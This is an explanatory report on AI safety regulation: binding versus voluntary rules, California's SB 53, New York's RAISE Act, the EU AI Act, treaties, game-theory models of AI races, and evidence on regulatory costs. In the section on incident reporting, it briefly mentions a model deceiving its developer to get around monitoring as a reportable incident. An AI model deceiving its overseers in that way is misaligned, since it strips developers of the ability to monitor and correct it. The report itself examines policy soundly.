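# Competitiveness and AI safety rules: why governments resist binding regulation and how proposals for global AI governance fare

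## What counts as a binding AI safety rule, and who could impose one?

AI safety rules are requirements and promises meant to stop artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Most of the current debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Many governments have publicly warned that these models could help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks, or that developers could lose control of them. Few have passed laws to address these risks, however, and no international body has the power to enforce a common rule. Competition is a large part of the reason. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) expected any attempt at global regulation to meet powerful opposing incentives, because the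 major powers and leading companies are competing for the economic and geopolitical rewards of AI.

A rule is binding when a law or treaty backs it and breaking it has legal consequences. A voluntary commitment is a promise by a company or government that no court or agency can enforce as law. The same measure, such as testing a model before release, can take either form.

### What safety rules ask of developers

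Testing before release is the most familiar demand. The developer, or an outsider it gives access to, checks the model for dangerous abilities and tries to break its safeguards. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document such tests. A duty to test does not settle what should follow from a bad result, and under most current rules the developer decides which results stop a release.

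Incident reporting rules require a developer to tell an authority when something has gone wrong, so what must be reported depends heavily on how the rule defines an incident. Under California's law on frontier models, SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the theft of a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. By contrast, a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count as an incident even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

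Many rules also require developers to protect model weights from their own staff as well as from outsiders, because stolen weights are so hard to recover. Another common requirement is an independent audit of whether the developer does what it claims. An audit's value depends on who chooses the auditor, how much the auditor may see and who reads the findings. One version of a California bill, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 and have a summary sent to the state's Attorney General, but the final law has no such requirement.

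Licensing rules go further by barring a developer from releasing a model (or, in stricter versions, training one) until an authority approves, much as a drug company needs approval for a new medicine. Limits on training are stricter still because they forbid making certain models at all. They might cap the number of computing operations a developer may use for training, or ban training beyond some level of ability until better safeguards exist. The laws now in force in California and the EU neither require licences for frontier models nor cap training. Both use the number of training operations only to determine which developers have duties.

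### From promise to national law

An imaginary San Francisco company with annual revenue of $10 billion has trained a model large enough to fall under both the Californian and the European law. It plans to release the model worldwide in March 2027. In the company's own tests, the model sometimes gives real help with steps towards a biological weapon.

If the company has made only voluntary commitments, it decides for itself what to do about that result. The most prominent voluntary commitments are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. Under the accord, the signatories should monitor their models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an external auditor and give an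 independent board committee oversight of this work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no deadlines at first. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later, but there is no date by which the auditors must finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). If the imaginary company had signed, it would have an auditor by March, but the audit might not be finished. It could also release the model against the auditor's advice without breaching any legal duty under the accord.

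Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). That description is fair, because a company that broke its word would risk its reputation and perhaps its customers, and would strengthen the case for the "laws or regulations" that the accord mentions as a later possibility. The company might also be sued if it had misled customers or investors about its safety practices, but the suit would be over the deception, not the broken promise.

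Voluntary arrangements can also be hard for outsiders to judge. The US government has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework.

A technical standard is more exact than a promise of this kind, but usually just as optional. The International Chamber of Commerce's policy paper *AI governance and standards* (2025) defines standards as documents that specify requirements, guidelines or characteristics of a product, service, process or system. Expert committees in organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write them. World trade law distinguishes voluntary standards from mandatory "technical regulations", and *The ‘Standard’ in the GATT/WTO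 TBT Agreements* traces this distinction through the history of the trade agreements.

ISO/IEC 42001 is the obvious example for AI. ISO describes it as the first international standard for an AI management system, which is roughly the set of policies and procedures an organisation uses to handle the risks of its AI. The San Francisco company could seek a certificate by showing an assessor that it has such procedures, follows them and keeps improving them. It would not have to show that any particular model is safe to release, and the standard sets no threshold of biological knowledge above which a model must not be released. If the company fell short, it could lose the certificate and possibly some contracts with customers who insist on one, but the state would not step in.

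A voluntary standard can carry legal weight when a law refers to it. In the EU, a harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested to support a law. A developer that complies with it benefits from a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators assume that the developer meets the legal duties the standard covers. A developer that doesn't follow the standard has to satisfy the Commission by other means. The standard remains formally voluntary, but most companies will probably find it easier to comply.

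A legislature passes national law, an agency or prosecutor enforces it, and courts settle disputes. Individual states can also make such law, and the EU can make it for its members. California's SB 53 would require the San Francisco company to publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one involving expert-level help with a biological weapon. By the day it releases a model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, since staff may use the model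 long before customers do.

Those provisions do not forbid releasing a model that helps with biological weapons. But a company violates the law if it fails to comply with its own framework, so if it wrote that it would never release such a model without certain safeguards, it has to keep to that. SB 53 therefore makes a company's promises enforceable while leaving most of their content to the company, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise little. The legislature argued that the law was needed because, although the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

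New York has followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles the Californian law in many respects, but lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU goes further than either state by requiring developers to mitigate the risks they find. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine providers that don't comply.

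| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Highest penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | State Attorney General |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State Attorney General |
| EU, AI Act | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

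Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* gives the Californian penalty, and the European Commission's *Article 101* gives the European one. New York's reporting deadline comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. New York's planned fines were much higher, at $10 million and $30 million, until the final amendment, described in the firm's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million in California and $300 million in the EU. All three laws are binding, but only the European fine is large enough to matter much compared with the profits from an early release.

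China also has binding rules. Klein and Patrick describe them as strict and aimed mainly at controlling information, and note that Chinese officials had already relaxed some of them for fear of stifling industry.

National law applies only to companies that operate or sell in the country, so a foreign rival that does neither can ignore it.

### Treaties, agencies and the United Nations

A treaty can extend a rule across borders, but only to the states that join, and it usually binds those states rather than the companies inside them. Suppose sixty countries agreed that no model with weapons-related abilities could be sold without a government inspection. If the United States joined, Congress would normally have to pass a law to carry out the agreement, and the San Francisco company would then face an American inspector. If the United States stayed out, the company could release its model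 at home as planned, although the sixty members could keep it out of their markets.

When a state breaks a treaty, the other members can protest, suspend some of their own obligations or take proportionate countermeasures. They can take the state to an international court only if it has accepted the court's jurisdiction. Many treaties also allow members to withdraw after giving notice. Joining is slow, too. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. Klein and Patrick thought that binding conventions would be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term, and that governments would begin with non-binding declarations. The declarations from international AI summits are non-binding, and the one from New Delhi in February 2026 emphasises "industry-led voluntary measures", as MeriTalk reported.

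States can also create an international agency by treaty, with only the powers they give it. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA cannot fine anyone. If its board finds that a country has broken its obligations, it reports this to the United Nations. An AI agency like this might examine the San Francisco company's test records or visit the data centres where the company trains its models. If the company refused, the agency would have to take the matter up with the US government.

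In 2023, three founders of OpenAI, including chief executive Sam Altman, proposed such an agency for the most capable systems, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea. Klein and Patrick judged that the search for a single institution had faded within a year. They expected a "regime complex" instead, a set of overlapping bodies with none in overall charge. A stronger agency is still legally possible. The European Commission, for example, can fine companies directly because the EU's members gave it that kind of power by treaty.

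The United Nations has two organs that could act on AI without a new treaty. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, makes binding decisions on internal matters such as the UN budget, but its resolutions to members are only recommendations. Even a unanimous resolution against releasing models that help with biological weapons would give the San Francisco company no new legal duty. Such resolutions can still help lead to binding law. The Assembly adopted the non-binding Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and two binding human rights treaties followed in 1966.

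The Security Council, by contrast, can bind all UN members, because under Article 25 of the UN Charter they agree to carry out its decisions, including those they had no part in making. In 2004 the Council used this power to require every state to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state groups. It could in principle do something similar for dangerous AI models, if it judged them a threat to international peace. The rule would again reach the San Francisco company through American law. But such a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom).

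### Where frontier developers are based

As of December 2026, the United States leads in AI. The strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leading laboratories have stronger ones that they have not released. Chinese companies are some months behind and make the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Nearly all developers at or near the frontier therefore work where American or Chinese law can reach them. A treaty without these two countries could set conditions for selling AI in much of the world, but it could not stop a training run in California or Beijing. Either country can also veto a decision of the UN Security Council. Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety* reported in September 2025 that the American government had told the UN it rejects centralised international control of AI. Neither country can settle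 the matter alone, because a strict law in one leaves developers in the other free to carry on.

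## Why might rivals avoid rules that would leave them all safer?

A strict AI law leaves most foreign developers free to carry on, so a government considering one has to guess what its rivals will do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why governments that all want safety may still end up without rules.

### Two states, careful or fast

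In a hypothetical case, two states are developing advanced AI. Each can be careful, making its developers test their models and hold back unsafe ones, or fast, letting them release what they like. The states choose once, at the same time. The table gives invented payoffs for one state, where higher is better. The other state faces the same payoffs.

| A state's own choice | If the rival is careful | If the rival is fast |
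|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 0 |
| Fast | 4 | 1 |

If its rival is careful, a state gets 4 points by racing and 3 by being careful. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by being careful. Racing is better by one point either way, so both states race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after two suspects who each do better by betraying the other and so both end up worse off than if they had kept silent. A government in this position can believe that AI needs rules and still refuse to adopt them. A mutual promise doesn't help much, because each side would gain by breaking it.

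Now suppose that racing risks a disaster that would hit both states, and that this cuts the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2. Against a careful rival, care now pays 3 and racing only 2, so neither state has a reason to abandon mutual care. But mutual racing is stable too, because care still pays nothing against a fast rival. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or more broadly a coordination game, and the result depends on trust. If a state thinks its rival will be careful with probability q, care is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Care is better when q is above one half. (A shared disaster should really lower every payoff in which anyone races. Taking 2 points off all of them gives the same answer.)

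A penalty can substitute for trust between rivals. If, under the first set of payoffs, a state that races has a probability p of being caught and losing 2 points, racing is worth 4 − 2p on average against a careful rival and 1 − 2p against a fast one. Care is still worth 3 and 0. Once p exceeds one half, care is the better choice in both cases, whatever the state believes about its rival.

A penalty deters racing only if the chance of detection exceeds the gain from racing divided by the penalty. The same calculation applies to a company under national law. Suppose the imaginary San Francisco company would earn an extra $50 million from an unlawfully early release. The maximum European fine of $300 million would deter it if the chance of being caught were above one in six. A single Californian fine of $1 million would not deter it even if detection were certain. Nobody can yet impose such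 a penalty on states.

### Which game are states playing?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, shows what separates the two games. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. In the report's model, the state that builds AGI first gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. A careful state has a chance x, below one half, of beating a fast one. If either state races, both lose c because of the added danger.

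Racing against a careful rival raises a state's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting the danger, c. If the gain is larger than c, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller, they are in a coordination game. For example, with A at 10, B at 2 and x at one quarter, the gain is 2, so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 2. Which game they are in therefore depends on how much a lead is worth and how dangerous racing is, and governments can reasonably disagree about both.

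The best argument that this is a prisoner's dilemma is that states care about relative strength. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own capability minus a share of its rival's, and notes that defeat by a stronger opponent is an immediate danger while losing control of AI is a future one. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner doubted in 2024 that arms control could hold, because a country a few months behind might stay behind for good.

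Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that these same assumptions favour restraint. If superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) really would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race towards it would also raise the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology. States that want to survive would then prefer mutual restraint, provided they could trust each other. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back against a careful rival once the probability of disaster passes 10%. If disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The calculation is sound, but it assumes that nothing is lost if nobody builds superintelligence. One reader replied that a leader who expected the technology to save him from ageing and death might value winning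 far more.

Without trust, fear of disaster may never be enough to stop rivals from racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it cannot be, because the fear of coming second keeps everyone racing however large the shared catastrophe is. The stag hunt shows how this can happen. If a state's rival is going to race anyway, the disaster lowers the state's payoff by the same amount whether it races or holds back. Racing therefore stays one point ahead, whether the disaster takes away 2 points or 200.

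*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different answer because only the winner's precautions count in its model. A state that pauses to make its system safe might still win, and would then prevent the disaster. The paper assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, its formulas give two thresholds for the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning. If the harm is less than about 1.6 times the benefit, both states race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, each would pause only if it trusted the other to pause. Above 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced. The thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser could still expect 30% of the winner's benefits. When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the weaker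 one races to catch up.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed 15%, and two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Still, the disagreement between the two models shows that a bigger potential disaster leads a state to restrain itself unilaterally only if that restraint makes the disaster less likely.

### More rivals, more hostility, more information

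Real races have more than two competitors, and those competitors know something about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) proposed the model that much of the later work builds on. In this model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

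A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, µ, is the importance of skill relative to risk-taking. When µ is high, dropping all precautions can rarely make up for a lack of skill.

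Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team then reduces its precautions slightly, its chance of winning rises by the reduction divided by µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting another team win. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now riskier. The teams settle where the gain and the loss balance, at s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is above 1, they take every precaution. The table applies the model's formulas with µ set at 2.

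| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know nobody's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes disaster more likely. Adding teams does too, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, adding teams makes it more likely that the winner is strong enough not to cut corners. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that a later model by Bueno de Mesquita and others also finds that splitting an industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed.

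More surprisingly, information about their relative positions can make teams less careful. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay in front. Neither temptation arises when no team knows where it stands.

The teams in this model choose their precautions once and cannot react to each other, so the result does not by itself justify secrecy between the United States and China. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that keep advancing until each decides to stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go beyond a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster strikes. Knowing how close a rival is can therefore encourage firms to cut corners, but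 learning promptly that it has stopped makes restraint possible. When trust is only moderate, however, learning sooner can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

### When a rule would help and when it would hurt

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when a safety rule would improve matters. In its model, developers race each other in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more, rather than calculating the best strategy. This method is borrowed from the study of evolution.

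In one model, developers race over many rounds, with a small benefit in each and a large prize at the end. Safe developers pay for precautions and move at speed 1. Unsafe ones skip these and move at a higher speed s, but with probability p<sub>r</sub> a setback wipes out all their earnings. They may also be found out in any round and lose that round's benefit. A third group starts safely and then copies the opponent's last move.

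When the prize is close, speed matters most. If all developers are unsafe, they reach the prize s times as fast as if all were safe, but they run a risk p<sub>r</sub> of losing it. The group therefore does better with safety when p<sub>r</sub> is above 1 − 1/s, or 33% when s is 1.5. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, which encourages others to copy it. Safe behaviour spreads only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78% for the same speed. Between 33% and 78%, it does not spread even though it would be better for the group.

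Between 33% and 78%, developers race even though they would all earn more by being safe, so a rule would help them. Above 78%, they are careful without one. Below 33%, a rule would make them poorer, because the extra speed is worth the risk. With more than two developers, the middle range extends upwards, and there is no longer a range in which care spreads without a rule.

Opponents of regulation can fairly cite this as evidence that a well-meant rule may do harm. However, the model defines "social welfare" as the developers' average payoff. In a setback, developers lose at most what they have earned, and people outside the race lose nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, which gives companies too little reason to prevent them. A 30% risk may be worth taking when a developer could lose only its own project,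 but it is obviously not when the result could be an engineered pandemic. The warning about harmful rules is therefore convincing only where developers bear most of the damage themselves.

When the prize is far off, the earnings in each round matter more, and safe and conditionally safe developers do best. Strict monitoring can then discourage some risks that would have been worth taking. Abraham and colleagues find something similar for states that choose repeatedly. A state can threaten to race forever if its rival races once, and this can keep both careful. But the arrival of AGI ends the game, so the threat gives them less reason to hold back if both expect AGI within a few years than if they expect it in thirty.

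### Why competition sometimes raises standards

Besides competing in research, governments engage in regulatory competition, adjusting their rules to attract or keep companies, investment and talent. If each government weakens its rules because others do, the result is a race to the bottom. This is the first two-state game, with "strict" and "lax" in place of "careful" and "fast". The argument holds only if strict rules are costly, and how costly they are has to be measured.

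In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, the political scientist David Vogel described how competition can also make rules stricter. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States. Carmakers wanted to sell in such a large market, so they built cars that met the limits. Other states and eventually Congress then moved towards California's standards. Companies that have paid to meet a strict rule also have a reason to want their competitors bound by it. Vogel called this the "California effect". He contrasted it with the "Delaware effect", named after the small state whose company law has attracted a large share of American corporations.

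The legal scholar Anu Bradford extended the idea to the EU in 2012 and called it the Brussels effect. A company follows EU rules outside Europe if it can't afford to give up the European market and finds it cheaper to make one version of its product to the strict standard than to make several. The regulator must also be able to enforce the rule, and the company must not be able to escape it by moving. A rule on sales meets that last condition because it applies to whatever is sold in Europe, wherever the seller is based. A strict government then has less reason to fear its companies leaving, which reduces the temptation in the first game.

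Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied this to the draft EU AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They tentatively expected parts of the law to spread through companies' products and through other governments copying it.

For frontier models, the effect is likely to be uneven. The San Francisco company would train one model for the whole world, so it would also learn about the version it sells in Ohio from tests carried out for Brussels. But it could release the model later in Europe, or use stronger safeguards there than elsewhere. The European market also gives Brussels little leverage over a model that a company uses only internally or supplies only to the American military. Imitation doesn't always raise standards either. New York cut its planned fines by 90% when it aligned its law with California's.

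Customers can also push standards up. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that build products on another company's AI and bear some of the cost when it goes wrong. They will pay more for safer AI, and competition among them generally leads the developer to invest more in safety. This should help prevent errors that embarrass a bank or a hospital, but it does much less to prevent harm to people who aren't customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

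### Does talk of a race create one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that both an AI race and describing AI as a race are risky. The two-state games show when the description itself would be risky. In the prisoner's dilemma, it makes no difference, because racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. In the stag hunt, a government that hears every day that its rival is racing may come to believe the rival is less than 50% likely to be careful. It then races, and the rival sees it do so. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a government that believes it is in a race will want to avoid rules that slow its own developers and to slow everyone else's.

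Some evidence suggests that talk of an AI race with China has been exaggerated. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The article also notes that China's main AI plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy.

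The article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it doesn't independently test his thesis. Its critics can also fairly reply that the heads of several Chinese companies have said they want to build AGI, and that China's models are only months behind the American ones. A rival can catch up without announcing a race, and a company that profits from a warning may still be right. The objection is a good reason to check what China is doing before acting on fear of it, but it doesn't show that the competition is imaginary.

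### Are the racers states or companies?

The models of rival states also leave out the people who build AI. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments steer their companies, but in practice companies train the frontier AI models and decide when to release them. Roussel and colleagues concede that real national policy results from many smaller contests, such as elections.

Some leaders of AI companies describe a problem of trust much like the stag hunt. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would join. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In September, Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up, and Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Critics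 answered that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask whether two profit-seeking firms could hold back without a government forcing them to. In their model, the danger grows as the leading firm's capabilities get further ahead of what safety research can handle. The firms race when the danger is low, and the leader waits for safety research to catch up when it is high. At levels in between, either pattern can last. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest capabilities, as the leading laboratories can with models they haven't released. The firms in this model fear a disaster only because it would end their profits, so they may well keep racing at a level of danger that the public would find unacceptable.

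If the race is between companies, the case for national law is stronger. A government can place every developer on its territory under the same rule and fine those that break it, which no company can do to its competitors. An American law could end a race between OpenAI and Anthropic, but not a race with China, so a government worried about the latter would still have to choose between caution and speed.

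## How much do safety rules cost a country in innovation and AI capability?

Some politicians think a country that adopts safety rules gives up its lead in AI. In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned the EU that it was "late to the race" in AI because of its digital rules, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025).

AI laws are too new to provide much evidence of their effects. California's took effect in January 2026, New York's has not yet taken effect, and the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems until at least December 2027. Most measurements come from older rules, and they are useful for judging AI laws only where the older rules work in a similar way.

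### What Europe's privacy law did to start-ups and apps

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how organisations collect and use personal data. It took effect on 25 May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue. Economists have studied it more closely than any other digital rule.

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture capital deals in the EU with those elsewhere between January 2014 and April 2019. After the regulation took effect in May 2018, the monthly number of EU deals fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was about 31% for ventures that relied more heavily on data. Those ventures saw no such fall before the regulation took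 effect, which makes it more likely that the regulation was the cause.

However, the 26.1% is a relative figure and may overstate Europe's own loss. Suppose that Europe and America each had 100 deals a month and the law moved ten of Europe's to America. Europe would have lost 10% of its deals, but its total would have fallen by 18% relative to America's. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, so diversion to America can't explain the whole fall. The data also end eleven months after the law took effect, and the damage was greatest in the first six. Some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

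US investors accounted for some of the lost investment. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that US investors did fewer deals in the EU after the law took effect, especially with newer and data-related ventures. They partly offset this by joining deals that European investors led.

A second study, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by 47.2%. The apps that disappeared had accounted for only about 3.3% of usage, so the drop in new apps mattered more. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so fewer launches meant fewer successes, and the number of new apps that reached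 100,000 installations fell by 40%. The study estimated that consumers would eventually lose about 32% of the benefit they get from apps, or about 13% if apps are much closer substitutes than it assumed.

This study has no control group, because the GDPR protects people in the EU wherever the developer is based and so affected apps all over the world. In the year after it took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did between 37.7% and 50% of those from six countries outside the EU. The cause could be the law or something else that affected developers everywhere. In *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) proposed a plausible alternative, which is Google's removal of outdated apps. Google had announced this clear-out, its first big one in ten years, in December 2017. Apple, which had always removed old apps, had no similar collapse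 in its store.

That criticism weakens the figure for departures more than the one for new apps, because the number of new apps fell by about half in Apple's store too, although a maturing market could also explain a fall in both stores. Janßen and colleagues also found some direct evidence in a survey of 650 German developers. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Europe therefore lost some products because of the law, but a third of all apps is probably too high an estimate.

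How well the GDPR studies predict the cost of AI safety rules depends on the rule. The GDPR applies to almost every company that handles personal data, including individual developers of free apps, and it restricts the targeted advertising that many of them rely on for income. California's SB 53 places most of its duties on a few very large developers and doesn't limit how they earn money, so the GDPR studies probably exaggerate what a law like SB 53 would cost. They are a better guide to the parts of the EU AI Act that cover thousands of smaller companies.

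### Why some French companies stay small

French companies take on several labour-law duties when they reach 50 employees, such as setting up a works council and a health and safety committee. Many companies stop growing just short of that number, which lets economists study how a regulatory burden affects innovation.

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen, 2023) found an unusually low share of innovating companies just below 50 employees, the threshold at which the rules apply. Because this could have other causes, the paper also examined how companies responded when demand rose in their export markets. Companies usually innovate more when demand rises, but those just below the threshold responded much less, presumably because growth would have brought them under the rules.

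Aghion and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate the effect on the whole country. They found that the rules work like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduce innovation by 5.7%, which lowers annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. After twenty years, the economy would be about 2% smaller than without the rules. That is a real loss, but far less serious than losing a technological lead. The drop in innovation was confined to minor improvements, because a company that expects to cross the threshold anyway has a reason to aim for an invention big enough to take it well past.

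AI laws have thresholds too. Most of SB 53's duties, for example, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But a frontier developer that kept its revenue below that level would struggle to pay for its next model, whereas a French workshop can operate comfortably with 49 employees. The French result is therefore more of a warning about rules that start at a small size, where companies can realistically choose to stay below the threshold.

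### The disputed bill for the AI Act

In 2021, long before the AI Act became law, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated for the European Commission what complying with it would cost. For a high-risk system, meaning one for a sensitive use such as hiring or credit, that cost €170,000 to develop, they estimated that meeting the draft law's requirements would add about €29,000, or 17%. A company without a quality management system would have to spend another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up.

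The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, used these figures in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021). It predicted that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Laurer, Renda and Yeung answered in *Clarifying the Costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to make up 5% to 15% of all AI systems. Even for those, the figure assumed that a company was doing none of the required work already.

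The reply's arithmetic is right. If one system in ten is high-risk, an extra 17% on each of those adds 1.7% to total spending on AI systems. But a small company whose only product is hiring software would pay the full 17%, and perhaps the cost of the management system too. Privacy law was also harder on small companies. *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (Bradford, 2024) reports that America's 500 largest companies spent an average of $16 million each preparing for the GDPR. Companies that large can easily absorb the expense, but a start-up can't raise that much money.

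Both 2021 estimates predate ChatGPT, and neither covers the duties the EU later added for frontier models. As a rough calculation, if the imaginary San Francisco company hired 100 people for testing, security and paperwork at $500,000 each per year, it would spend $50 million a year, or 0.5% of its $10 billion revenue. For a company of that size, the time it takes to comply with a rule is likely to matter more than the money.

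One of the few direct tests of an AI restriction comes from Italy, where the data protection authority's intervention made ChatGPT unavailable for about a month in 2023. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared the output of more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Experienced Italian programmers became less productive at routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. Models have improved greatly since then, so losing access today would probably reduce productivity much more.

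### Is regulation the reason Europe fell behind?

Europe is clearly weak in technology. European companies account for less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest online platforms, while American companies account for 73%. Bradford, who coined the term "Brussels effect", argues that digital regulation is not the main reason for this.

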